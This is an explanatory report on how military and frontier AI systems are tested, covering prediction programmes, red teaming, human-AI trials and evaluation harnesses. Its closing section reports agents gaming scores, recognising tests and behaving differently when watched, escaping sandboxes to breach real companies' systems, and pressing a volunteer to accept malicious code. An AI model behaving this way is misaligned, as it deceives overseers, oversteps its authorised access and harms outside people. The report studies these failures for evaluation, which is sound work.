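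The second level also includes composition, where a task combines several skills. An assistant that summarises well and translates well may still fail when it has to summarise a report written in a foreign language. At the third level, researchers would start from the problem and work out the design, using properties of an architecture that hold before any training.

DARPA divided the work between theory teams, which derive mathematical results and write software to demonstrate them, and evaluation teams, which test those results at scale. No organisation can do both, so theory teams cannot evaluate their own work. This is similar to the separation between a contractor and a test agency. The call required evaluation teams to test open models such as Llama and at least one model of another kind, for example an image generator.

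The programme has two 18-month phases. Phase 1 covers specific problems and classes of problems, and phase 2 covers combinations of classes and the choice of architecture. Each phase ends with evaluations and demonstrations. DARPA told bidders to assume a start on 15 January 2025, so phase 1 would have ended in July 2026. But it made at least one award as late as May 2025, and 18 months from then would be November 2026.

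### What the 5% target would prove

If the test value is 80%, a prediction within 5% lies between 76% and 84%, or between 75% and 85% if the target means percentage points. Checking whether a prediction meets this target requires a reasonably large test. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will score more than 5 points too high or too low about a fifth of the time, so even a theory that predicted the true accuracy exactly would miss the target that often. On 1,000 questions, this would almost never happen.

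Meeting the target would also fall short of the programme's ambition. The call suggests a check called leave-*k*-out cross-validation, in which evaluators withhold some questions from a set, predict the results and repeat with other questions. Because the withheld questions come from the same set as the rest, the check resembles the easier condition in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where methods with no theory of language models did well. A theory team could pass by fitting a good statistical formula and still be unable to predict how a model will respond to rewordings or real work. DARPA gives the need for such predictions as its reason for the programme.

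Meeting the same target would be impressive for unfamiliar tasks, or for a model much stronger than any in the data. The significance of a success in AIQ will therefore depend mainly on how much the evaluation teams' tests differ from the data the theory teams used.

### One route to a guarantee

The call names several mathematical tools that might support a guarantee at the level of specific problems. One is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a quantity can change. Let *s*(*x*) be the system's score on input *x*, and *d*(*x*, *y*) the distance between two inputs. The score has a Lipschitz bound *L* if, for every pair of inputs,

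|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Suppose L is 0.5 and the system scores 0.9 on a tested input. At a distance of 0.2, the score can change by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so it must be at least 0.8. At a distance of 1, it must be at least 0.4. Beyond 1.8, the bound allows any score down to zero. Unlike a statistical prediction, the bound holds for every input within its range, so one test covers all nearby inputs, including any an attacker might choose.

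To use the bound, testers need a sensible measure of distance between inputs and a value of L that holds for all of them. Engineers can measure the distance between two radar targets in metres. They might compare texts by their embeddings, but a small change in wording can reverse the meaning. "The bridge will carry tanks" and "The bridge will not carry tanks" are close by most measures. If they are 0.05 apart, and the assistant handles the first correctly (a score of 1) but fails completely on the second (a score of 0), L must be at least 20. A tested score of 0.9 then guarantees nothing beyond a distance of 0.045, which might not reach even the next rewording, so the bound is still true but has no practical use.

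Finding L is also difficult. The steepest change among the tested inputs gives only a minimum for L, because a steeper one may lie between untested inputs. Engineers can instead calculate a value that L cannot exceed, by bounding how much each layer of the network can stretch distances and multiplying the bounds. This value can be far larger than L. For 40 layers with a bound of 1.5 each, it would be about 11 million.

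Even with a good value of L, covering the possible inputs could take too many tests. Suppose ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each input, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference between their corresponding numbers. Testers would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, tests to have a tested input within 0.2 of every possible input. Text embeddings can contain thousands of numbers, and for 3,072 of them the same calculation gives a number of tests more than 1,400 digits long. Real texts occupy only a small part of that space, so testers would need fewer tests in practice, but they would have to show which part the texts occupy.

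Researchers can make guarantees more useful by changing the system so that small edits matter less. One way is smoothing, where the system combines its answers to many altered copies of an input, for example by majority vote. Suppose each copy randomly hides 90% of the words, and 75% of the copies lead to the same answer. Replacing one word can affect only the 10% of copies that show it, so at least 65% still give the original answer. After two replacements, at least 56% do, but after three the share could fall to 48%, which is no longer a majority. The system's answer is therefore certain to stay the same when any two words are replaced.

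That guarantee could help a classifier that sorts messages by subject, but it would do little for the summariser, which cannot write a good summary from a tenth of the words. Smoothing also makes an answer stable without making it correct, since hiding a word such as "not" could make the wrong answer very stable.

Soheil Feizi, Furong Huang and Andrew Wilson, of the University of Maryland and New York University, are working on smoothing with DARPA money. Their project, described in the University of Maryland's announcement *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, aims to make language models respond consistently when a prompt is reworded. The team will also study what makes models generalise to unfamiliar tasks and how to protect them from malicious prompts. These aims are close to AIQ's, but the announcement does not name the programme, so the award may be part of another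 one.

### Awards and first results

Kitware, an American software company, is one of AIQ's evaluation teams and has a contract worth $3.7 million. Its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes MAGNET (Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit), which compares the theory teams' predictions with what full-scale models do on large datasets. Kitware also plans to generate difficult problems from outside the original subject area. The 5% target would be much harder to meet on those problems than on questions withheld from the same set.

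MAGNET uses evaluation cards, which record the claims about a system, the constraints on those claims and other essential details. Kitware calls a card a "contract" between developers and evaluators. A card for the summariser might claim that a named version of the model keeps at least 90% of the key points in bundles of up to twenty English reports, as marked by a stated method. If both sides agree on the card before the test, the developer cannot respond to a poor result by saying that the claim never covered long reports. The card cannot ensure that the claim is worth testing, and a cautious developer could make it very narrow. Kitware's description is a company's account of its own product, and it covers plans more than results.

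Other awards are smaller or less well documented. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a copy of a federal contract notice, records a $1,768,725 award to SRI International, a California research institute, on 15 May 2025.

A further AIQ award supported *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the many gaps in public records of test results. Most prediction methods need models to have answered the same questions, but in one large collection of results, 59% of pairs of models had no benchmark in common.

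Helm and colleagues therefore compare models by their answers to similar questions. They turn every question and answer into an embedding, then measure how alike two models' answers are, giving more weight to pairs of questions that resemble each other. They use these measurements to place the models in an eight-dimensional space, where models that answer alike are close together. To predict a model's score on a benchmark, they average the scores of the five models closest to it. They can also combine that prediction with the model's score on the few questions it has answered.

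They tested the method on two collections, HELM (93 models and 18 tasks) and Every Eval Ever (45 models and 16 tasks). Each model answered its own random selection of questions, either one or eight per task. When they predicted a model's scores, they left out all other models from the same developer, which made the test harder. The table gives the average error in points on a 100-point scale.

| Method | HELM, 1 question | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
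|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the model's own answers | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Item response theory | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Map of similar models | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Map blended with own answers | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

Item response theory did badly on HELM because the models had no common set of questions from which to estimate difficulty. If one model fails question A and another passes question B, the difference could be due to the models or the questions. The map did best when there was very little information. With eight questions per task on HELM, the plain average was already better than the map, and the blend was better than either.

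These errors do not strictly meet AIQ's target. The best average error is 5.0 points, so some individual predictions must have missed by more than that. But the experiment used only eight questions per task and was not one of DARPA's formal evaluations.

Helm and colleagues also prove that, given enough other models to learn from, their method of using similar questions will, with high probability, predict at least as accurately as using only identical ones. The theorem compares two methods of prediction but sets no limit on the error for any particular model, so a buyer could not use it as a guarantee.

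The experiments removed answers from the records at random, but the gaps in real records are not random. Helm and colleagues point out that whether anyone has run a model on a benchmark depends on the model's developer, its release date and how well people expect it to do. If developers publish only their better results, predictions based on them will probably be too high.

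## How are attacks and human use tested?

The predictions DARPA is paying for concern a model that answers questions by itself, with nobody trying to make it fail. Once the assistant that summarises intelligence reports is in service, an adversary may attack it, perhaps by getting a misleading document into the archive, and an analyst has to decide how far to trust each summary. Testers study attacks mainly by red teaming, and the best way to study human use is a controlled trial.

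### What a red team can measure

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cites a NIST definition under which a red team imitates an adversary's attack. The team must therefore first decide which adversary to imitate. In a white-box test, the attackers can inspect the model's internal parameters. In a black-box test, they see only its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box test falls between the two. For the summariser, an outsider might only be able to publish text that ends up in the archive. A corrupt administrator could edit the assistant's standing instructions, which a defence against the outsider may do nothing to prevent.

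Most attacks on AI fall into a few broad classes. Attackers can alter the input while the system is in use, corrupt the training data, or extract information about that data or the model. They can also give a language model malicious instructions, either directly in the prompt or hidden in a document it will process.

The team also needs a rule for what counts as a finding. For the summariser, the rule might be "a planted document makes the summary omit or reverse a key point in at least three runs out of ten". Without a rule, one tester may count forty rewordings of the same trick as forty findings, and another may count them as one.

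Even with a good rule, the number of findings is not a failure rate. A failure rate is the share of cases that fail in a sample that represents real use, whereas red teamers look for cases that fail and pursue the promising ones. The number of findings rises with the team's size, skill and time, even if the system stays the same. A system with 50 findings after a month of expert attacks may well be safer than one with five after an afternoon.

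Testers can get more information from a red team if they record every attempt. If a summariser resists 99% of attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through within 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance within 300. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer. A success rate means little unless the testers also report how many attempts they allowed.

Comparing the findings of two separate teams can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain, which a single list of findings cannot. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 distinct faults and another finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 faults are also 30% of all the faults, the total is about 100. Together the teams have found 58, which leaves about 42. This estimate is probably too low, because both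 teams tend to find the easy faults.

### The military medicine pilot

In 2024 the US defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office ran a crowdsourced red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 findings of possible biases and vulnerabilities, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025).

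The participants were volunteers from the military health system. The organisers told them to simulate realistic situations, such as asking for clinical advice, and to use fictional cases instead of patients' records. The organisers also hid the models' identities to prevent bias, a department spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025).

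With these instructions, the exercise resembled a trial by likely users more than an enemy attack. That suits medicine, where a doctor's ordinary question may lead to more harm than a hostile one. Clinicians can also spot dangerous omissions in a summary that a security specialist would miss. But the exercise gives less evidence of what a determined attacker could do, and volunteers who are keen to try AI may not use it as their colleagues would.

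Participants averaged about four findings each. Neither account gives the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate even the success rate within the exercise. If each of 200 participants tried 20 prompts, there was one finding for every five attempts, but if each tried 200 prompts, there was one for every 50. The published total also combines three models and two uses, so it doesn't show which model was best or whether summarising was safer than giving advice.

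The department reported that some findings involved demographic bias, without giving details. Fictional cases make such bias easier to test, because a tester can change a patient's sex and leave everything else the same. Answers vary between runs, so a single pair proves little. If the model recommended a scan in 18 of 20 runs for the man and 9 of 20 for the woman, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

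Department officials planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises. Such a benchmark would be useful for checking that old faults do not return. It would be less fair for comparing models, because it would consist of questions that at least one of the three models had already failed. A new model could score better than those three simply because nobody had searched for its weaknesses.

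The office offered a financial bounty in an earlier exercise in spring 2024, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. Money can attract skilled attackers and keep them working longer. But paying for each finding gives participants a reason to submit many small ones, which makes the count even harder to interpret.

### SABER's attacks in the field

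Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) is DARPA's largest published effort to make red teaming more realistic. It concentrates on discriminative models, which interpret data such as camera images, and excludes generative ones. Its methods are still relevant because they address a general weakness in research on attacks.

Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the input and can often inspect the model. A real attacker must first gain access and then cope with changing light, weather and viewing angles. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks achieve in practice. This is plausible for a single attack but less clear for combinations. The programme's manager, Nathaniel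 Bastian, says researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to cause harm on the battlefield. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

SABER is to last 24 months and include two exercises of nine months each. In the first, a government red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make autonomous helicopter-type drones fail their missions. Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds tools from SABER's contractors in the other three.

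The red team gets no passwords, hidden access or copies of the model in advance. DARPA's answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), add that the organisers will vary how much the team knows about the system to see what difference access makes. Attacks must target the AI, so the team may interfere with the model to make the vehicle steer wrongly but may not take over the steering directly. Taking over the steering might prove only that the vehicle had an ordinary computer security problem.

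DARPA scores the attacks with a formula called the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights for the importance of each quantity. A higher score means a better attack. DARPA expects the score to exceed the baseline by 10% in month three of each exercise, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

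Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 km/h to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.3 and each weight is one third, the ARTE is 1/0.467, or 2.14. The red team could raise it by 40%, to 3.0, either by slowing the vehicle to 4 km/h, which reduces P to 0.2, or by leaving the speed at 12 km/h and reducing T and C to 0.2 each. The second option does no more damage than the original attack but is quicker and cheaper, which may matter a great deal in war. A commander who wants to know how the vehicle will perform under attack needs P on its own, together with the attackers' resources.

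The metric is for developing attack tools, but a vehicle with poor defences would also raise it. DARPA may also change the weights between the exercises, so the scores for ground vehicles and drones may not be comparable. The scoring may not be independent, because the government team both carries out the attacks and measures their effects, and the ARTE reflects that team's own performance most directly. In AIQ, by contrast, DARPA did not let theory teams evaluate themselves. The government team may include several laboratories and research centres, so DARPA could still assign the scoring to people who took no part in the attacks.

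At least three companies have contracts. Lockheed Martin received $4,699,075 on 1 February 2026, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a copy of the contract notice. DARPA announced a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems the same month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), which is also one of AIQ's evaluation teams, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop attacks in the physical world. If the programme's 24 months began in February 2026, the first exercise would run until about February 2027 and the programme would end in early 2028.

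A test of the summariser could borrow much of this design, including the baseline, the limits on access and the comparison with normal performance. However, the ratio P could make a successful attack look like a failure. If an attack removes only warnings about one enemy unit, it has succeeded completely, but the share of key points the assistant keeps might fall only from 90% to 88%, giving a P of 0.98.

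### People alone, AI alone, and people with AI

A red team can show that a chatbot sometimes gives biased medical advice, but not whether a doctor would follow it. To find out, testers have to compare people who use the system with people who do not.

The clearest design has three arms: people do a set of tasks without AI, the AI does the same tasks by itself, and people do them with the AI's help. Testers assign people and tasks to the arms at random. If people could choose, the keenest might pick the AI, or they might all use it on the easy tasks, and the results would reflect those choices as well as the tool.

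The main outcome should be the quality of the finished work. For the summariser, the finished work is the analyst's assessment, so in the AI-only arm the model has to write an assessment too. Experts should mark the assessments without knowing which arm they came from. Testers also record how long each task took and how demanding it was, usually with a questionnaire. They should also look for misplaced trust, where a person accepts a wrong AI output. The figures below are invented and refer to 100 bundles of reports.

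| Outcome | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct assessments, out of 100 | 76 | 82 | 80 |
| Correct on the 82 bundles the AI gets right | 67 | 82 | 76 |
| Correct on the 18 bundles the AI gets wrong | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Typical time per bundle | 50 minutes | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 62 | – | 48 |

The tool made analysts faster, less burdened and four points more accurate, so a trial with only the two human arms would look like a success. The AI-only arm shows that they would have been more accurate still if they had accepted every answer, because they rejected or spoiled six good answers and corrected only four of the 18 bad ones. Analysts without the tool got nine of those 18 bundles right, so the AI seems to have caused about five errors.

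The results suggest that the analysts need better ways to tell when the AI is wrong, such as links from each statement to its source. They aren't a reason for the headquarters to remove the analysts, because the errors analysts catch may be the most dangerous ones and someone has to be responsible for the assessment.

Misplaced trust in a good system is hard to measure because the system makes few errors. If a summariser drops a key point in 2% of its summaries, 100 tasks will include about two such errors, too few to show how often analysts notice them. Testers can add faulty summaries, but if they add too many, the analysts will become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work.

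Trials like this also need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from 76% to 80%, testers would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.76 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.04², or about 1,680 independent assessments in each human arm. At the times in the table, that is 2,240 hours of analysts' work, excluding the time to mark the results. Testers can reduce the number of assessments by having each analyst do some bundles with the AI and others without it, because differences between strong and weak analysts largely cancel out, as in the paired comparison of two models. No one should get the same bundle twice, because analysts remember what they have read.

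The Air Force already collects some of the right data. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, battle managers and software developers work side by side on AI tools for command and control. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a two-week event near Las Vegas where researchers gathered workload data from a joint Air Force and Space Force crew. The research lead, Elizabeth Frost, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. She may be right, but workload data from a crew with AI can establish this only when compared with data from a similar crew doing the same tasks without AI. The event was also meant to let operators' feedback shape the tools as developers built them. This is a good way to improve a tool, but the tool has to stay the same throughout a trial.

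### Mystic Depot

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, asked companies for a system that would combine many of these tests. The project, called Mystic Depot, consists of an evaluation harness that can test any AI system and a set of benchmarks for government work. Officials intend to use the harness in several programmes, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026).

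The announcement was an "area of interest", which the Defense Innovation Unit describes in an earlier solicitation document as a broader problem statement than a traditional government solicitation. Proposals were due by 24 March. The press reports cited here appeared before that deadline, so they describe what the government asked for, not what any company has built. They do not mention a budget.

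Peck, a defence journalist, reports that the harness should have a standard interface to which any vendor can connect a model. It should run the tests, score them, report the results and automatically evaluate new models as they come out. It has to work on ordinary networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. It should also simulate poor communications, run automated attacks and let experts compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The stated aim is to learn whether people with AI "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The analysts in the invented trial would fail that test because they did worse than the AI.

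The benchmarks should cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. Vendors must explain how they will identify the capabilities a mission needs, divide them into measurable tasks and set scoring criteria. They must also show that the benchmarks are valid and reliable, can distinguish between levels of performance, and resist gaming, according to ExecutiveGov. Vendors should use open models as a baseline for deciding what a good score is. Open models are a sensible choice because a tester can keep a copy and rerun it years later.

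Engineers could build some of this now, but other parts depend on unfinished research.

| Requirement | What testers can already do | What is still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Connect any vendor's model | Send the same tasks to different models through a common interface | Choose prompts and tools that favour no vendor |
| Simulate poor networks | Delay, drop or cut off messages in a repeatable way | Little, apart from choosing realistic conditions |
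| Automated red teaming | Repeat known attacks on every new version | Find new kinds of attack, and interpret a test with no findings |
| Compare people, AI and both | Run randomised trials | Do so quickly enough for each new model |
| Resist gaming | Keep questions secret and replace them | Detect subtle adaptation to the test |
| Valid mission benchmarks | Have experts define tasks and check the questions | Show that scores predict results in the mission |

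A poor network is probably the easiest condition to simulate, because engineers have long used software that slows or interrupts a connection in a controlled way. For example, testers can simulate a ship losing its link while the summariser is halfway through a bundle, and check whether it warns the crew that the summary is incomplete. This mostly tests the software around the model.

Connecting any model is also routine, but treating all vendors fairly is harder. Peck reports that the harness must give no systematic advantage to any vendor or type of architecture. Hardy and colleagues found that some models work better with one set of tools than another, so giving every model the same prompt and tools may favour one of them. If vendors instead adapt the set-up to their own models, the test also measures how much effort each vendor made. Testers could report both results, but this would double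 the cost. They also need to confine AI agents, which could otherwise act outside the test.

Automated red teaming works well for repeating old attacks after a supplier changes its model. A program can make thousands of attempts and record each one, so evaluators know the total, which the medical pilot's published results don't give. But a model that resists every stored attack may still be vulnerable to a new one, and developers who learn what the stored attacks are can train the model to resist them.

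Secrecy therefore matters for both the attacks and the benchmarks. Running a vendor's model inside a classified or air-gapped network keeps the questions away from the vendor. A vendor can still game the test to some extent by submitting many versions, seeing each score and gradually adapting to questions it has never read. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers found many of the faults in public benchmarks, but only people with the right clearance could check a top secret one. The government would need to pay for that checking, or errors in its benchmarks could go unnoticed.

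The requirements also conflict on speed. The government wants to assess new models as they are released, but a three-arm trial that uses more than 2,000 hours of analysts' time may finish after the supplier has replaced the model. A practical compromise would be to run the automated tests on every version and repeat the human trial only occasionally, or after a large change. That works only if the automated scores predict how well people will do with the AI, and testers would have to run several human trials to check whether they do.

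## What happens when an AI agent games or escapes its test?

Mystic Depot's harness would have to test agents as well as chatbots. An agent can use its tools to act on the test itself, which a model that only answers benchmark questions cannot do. Suppose the summarising assistant becomes an agent that searches the archive on its own, and the testers keep their list of key points on the same network. The agent could get a perfect score by finding the list. It might work more carefully than usual because the file names reveal that it is being tested. Its search might also continue into a live system that the testers never meant to include. Evaluators encountered versions of all three problems in 2025 and 2026.

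### Gaming the score

METR (2026), a non-profit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

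The test was meant to produce a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long humans take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the agent can run. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's successes and failures, using human working time where item response theory uses difficulty. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 10% of 64-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours.

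For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A hypothetical example shows how the estimates can differ so much. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, an agent succeeds honestly in two, fails in three without cheating, and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the testers discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above 50%, so only that scoring method gives a horizon longer than 16 hours. If the agent also cheats on most of the longer tasks and those runs count as successes, its success rate may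 stay above 50% across the whole suite, and the testers would have to extrapolate to estimate the horizon.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The standard rule treats cheating as failure, although the model might have completed the task without cheating if the shortcut had been closed. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that estimate's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The interval for the standard rule does not contain either of the other two estimates, so the choice of rule mattered more than the sampling error.

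The lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

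Other models cheat too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes cyber security tests that required models to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. Every model AISI checked tried to break the rules in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which led AISI to suspect that training methods matter more than capability alone. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that it searched the logs of its past evaluations and found both leaked solutions and attempts to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

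Reinforcement learning may encourage this behaviour, because it rewards whatever the grading program accepts. OpenAI tested the idea by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and an opposing authority dislikes it. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies then use the style. For example, if the first used it in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. OpenAI repeated the test with successive versions of its o3 model from a training run without safety training, and the later versions followed the grader's preference more often. This is direct evidence about only one run, but most developers of advanced models use reinforcement learning.

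### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study that tracked it through part of o3's training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test in 2% of cases early in the run and 20.6% by the end.

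*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a follow-up by OpenAI, adds that the run contained no alignment tests and took place before any safety training, so the model had not simply learned to recognise examples it had practised on. The follow-up also tracked metagaming, a broader category that includes any reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised beyond what the task describes. Metagaming also increased on capability tests, and in some tests it increased while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

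The 2025 study also examined whether awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. The model broke rules covertly more often when the researchers removed references to testing from its written reasoning, and less often when they inserted them. Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo Research, describes the effect in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* as clear but partial, and suggests that deleting the visible reasoning may not fully remove the model's recognition that it is being tested.

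*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests when asked. Each model read transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations, and answered several questions about where each came from. The models' AUROC, also called AUC, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. An AUROC of 0.89 means that, given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, the model rates the test as more likely to be a test 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

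Small differences between models mean little, because the result also depended on which AI system had written the real conversations. Every model found conversations involving Claude more realistic. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models detect unprompted, assuming that the models answer honestly.

What a model writes gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, so a tester who finds no mention of a test in a transcript has little reason to conclude that the model did not recognise one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. They found one in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of the network. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no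 sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would contain one.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (November 2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more harmful requests and so got better safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found little effect. The kind of test may explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports experiments on the open model Qwen3-32B that link compliance with harmful requests to reasoning that treats the prompt as a capability test. A model that refuses more in apparent safety tests and less in apparent capability tests could show almost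 no effect on average.

A simple formula shows what is at stake for anyone who relies on test results. Let *a* be the share of test cases that a model recognises as tests, and *u* the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. Let *g*₁ be its rate of good behaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and *g*₀ its rate otherwise. If nothing else differs between the test and real use,

test result − result in use = (*a* − *u*)(*g*₁ − *g*₀)

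Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 95% of the time otherwise, and never mistakes real work for a test. If it recognises 20% of the test cases, it scores 95.8%, close to the 95% that users will get. If it recognises 80%, it scores 98.2%, and users will see failures nearly three times as often as the testers did.

The rate in real use, *u*, seems low. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. It is harder to measure *a*. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

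### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents with reduced safeguards, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

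Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task, and they spent the following days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

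So the breach was also an attempt to game the score. Most of the agents already had the answer the test asked for, but they had concluded from published material about the test that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. Impossible tasks probably contributed to the breach. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

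*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed after repairs. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to the agents.

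In the other incidents, agents had internet access because of setup mistakes, not because they broke out. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber security test runs and found three in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Irregular, an outside firm, had supplied a test environment that should have been sealed but was connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI reported the same fault in tests that Irregular ran on its models. Meta disclosed that a configuration error in an external test had given one of its systems internet access, according to The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control*.

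Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached working systems and carried on. A newer research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. It mistook reality for a test, which is the reverse of evaluation awareness. The test was realistic and its prompt stated that the models had no internet access, so real systems looked like part of it.

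AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber security challenge. AISI had allowed internet access, because real attackers have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

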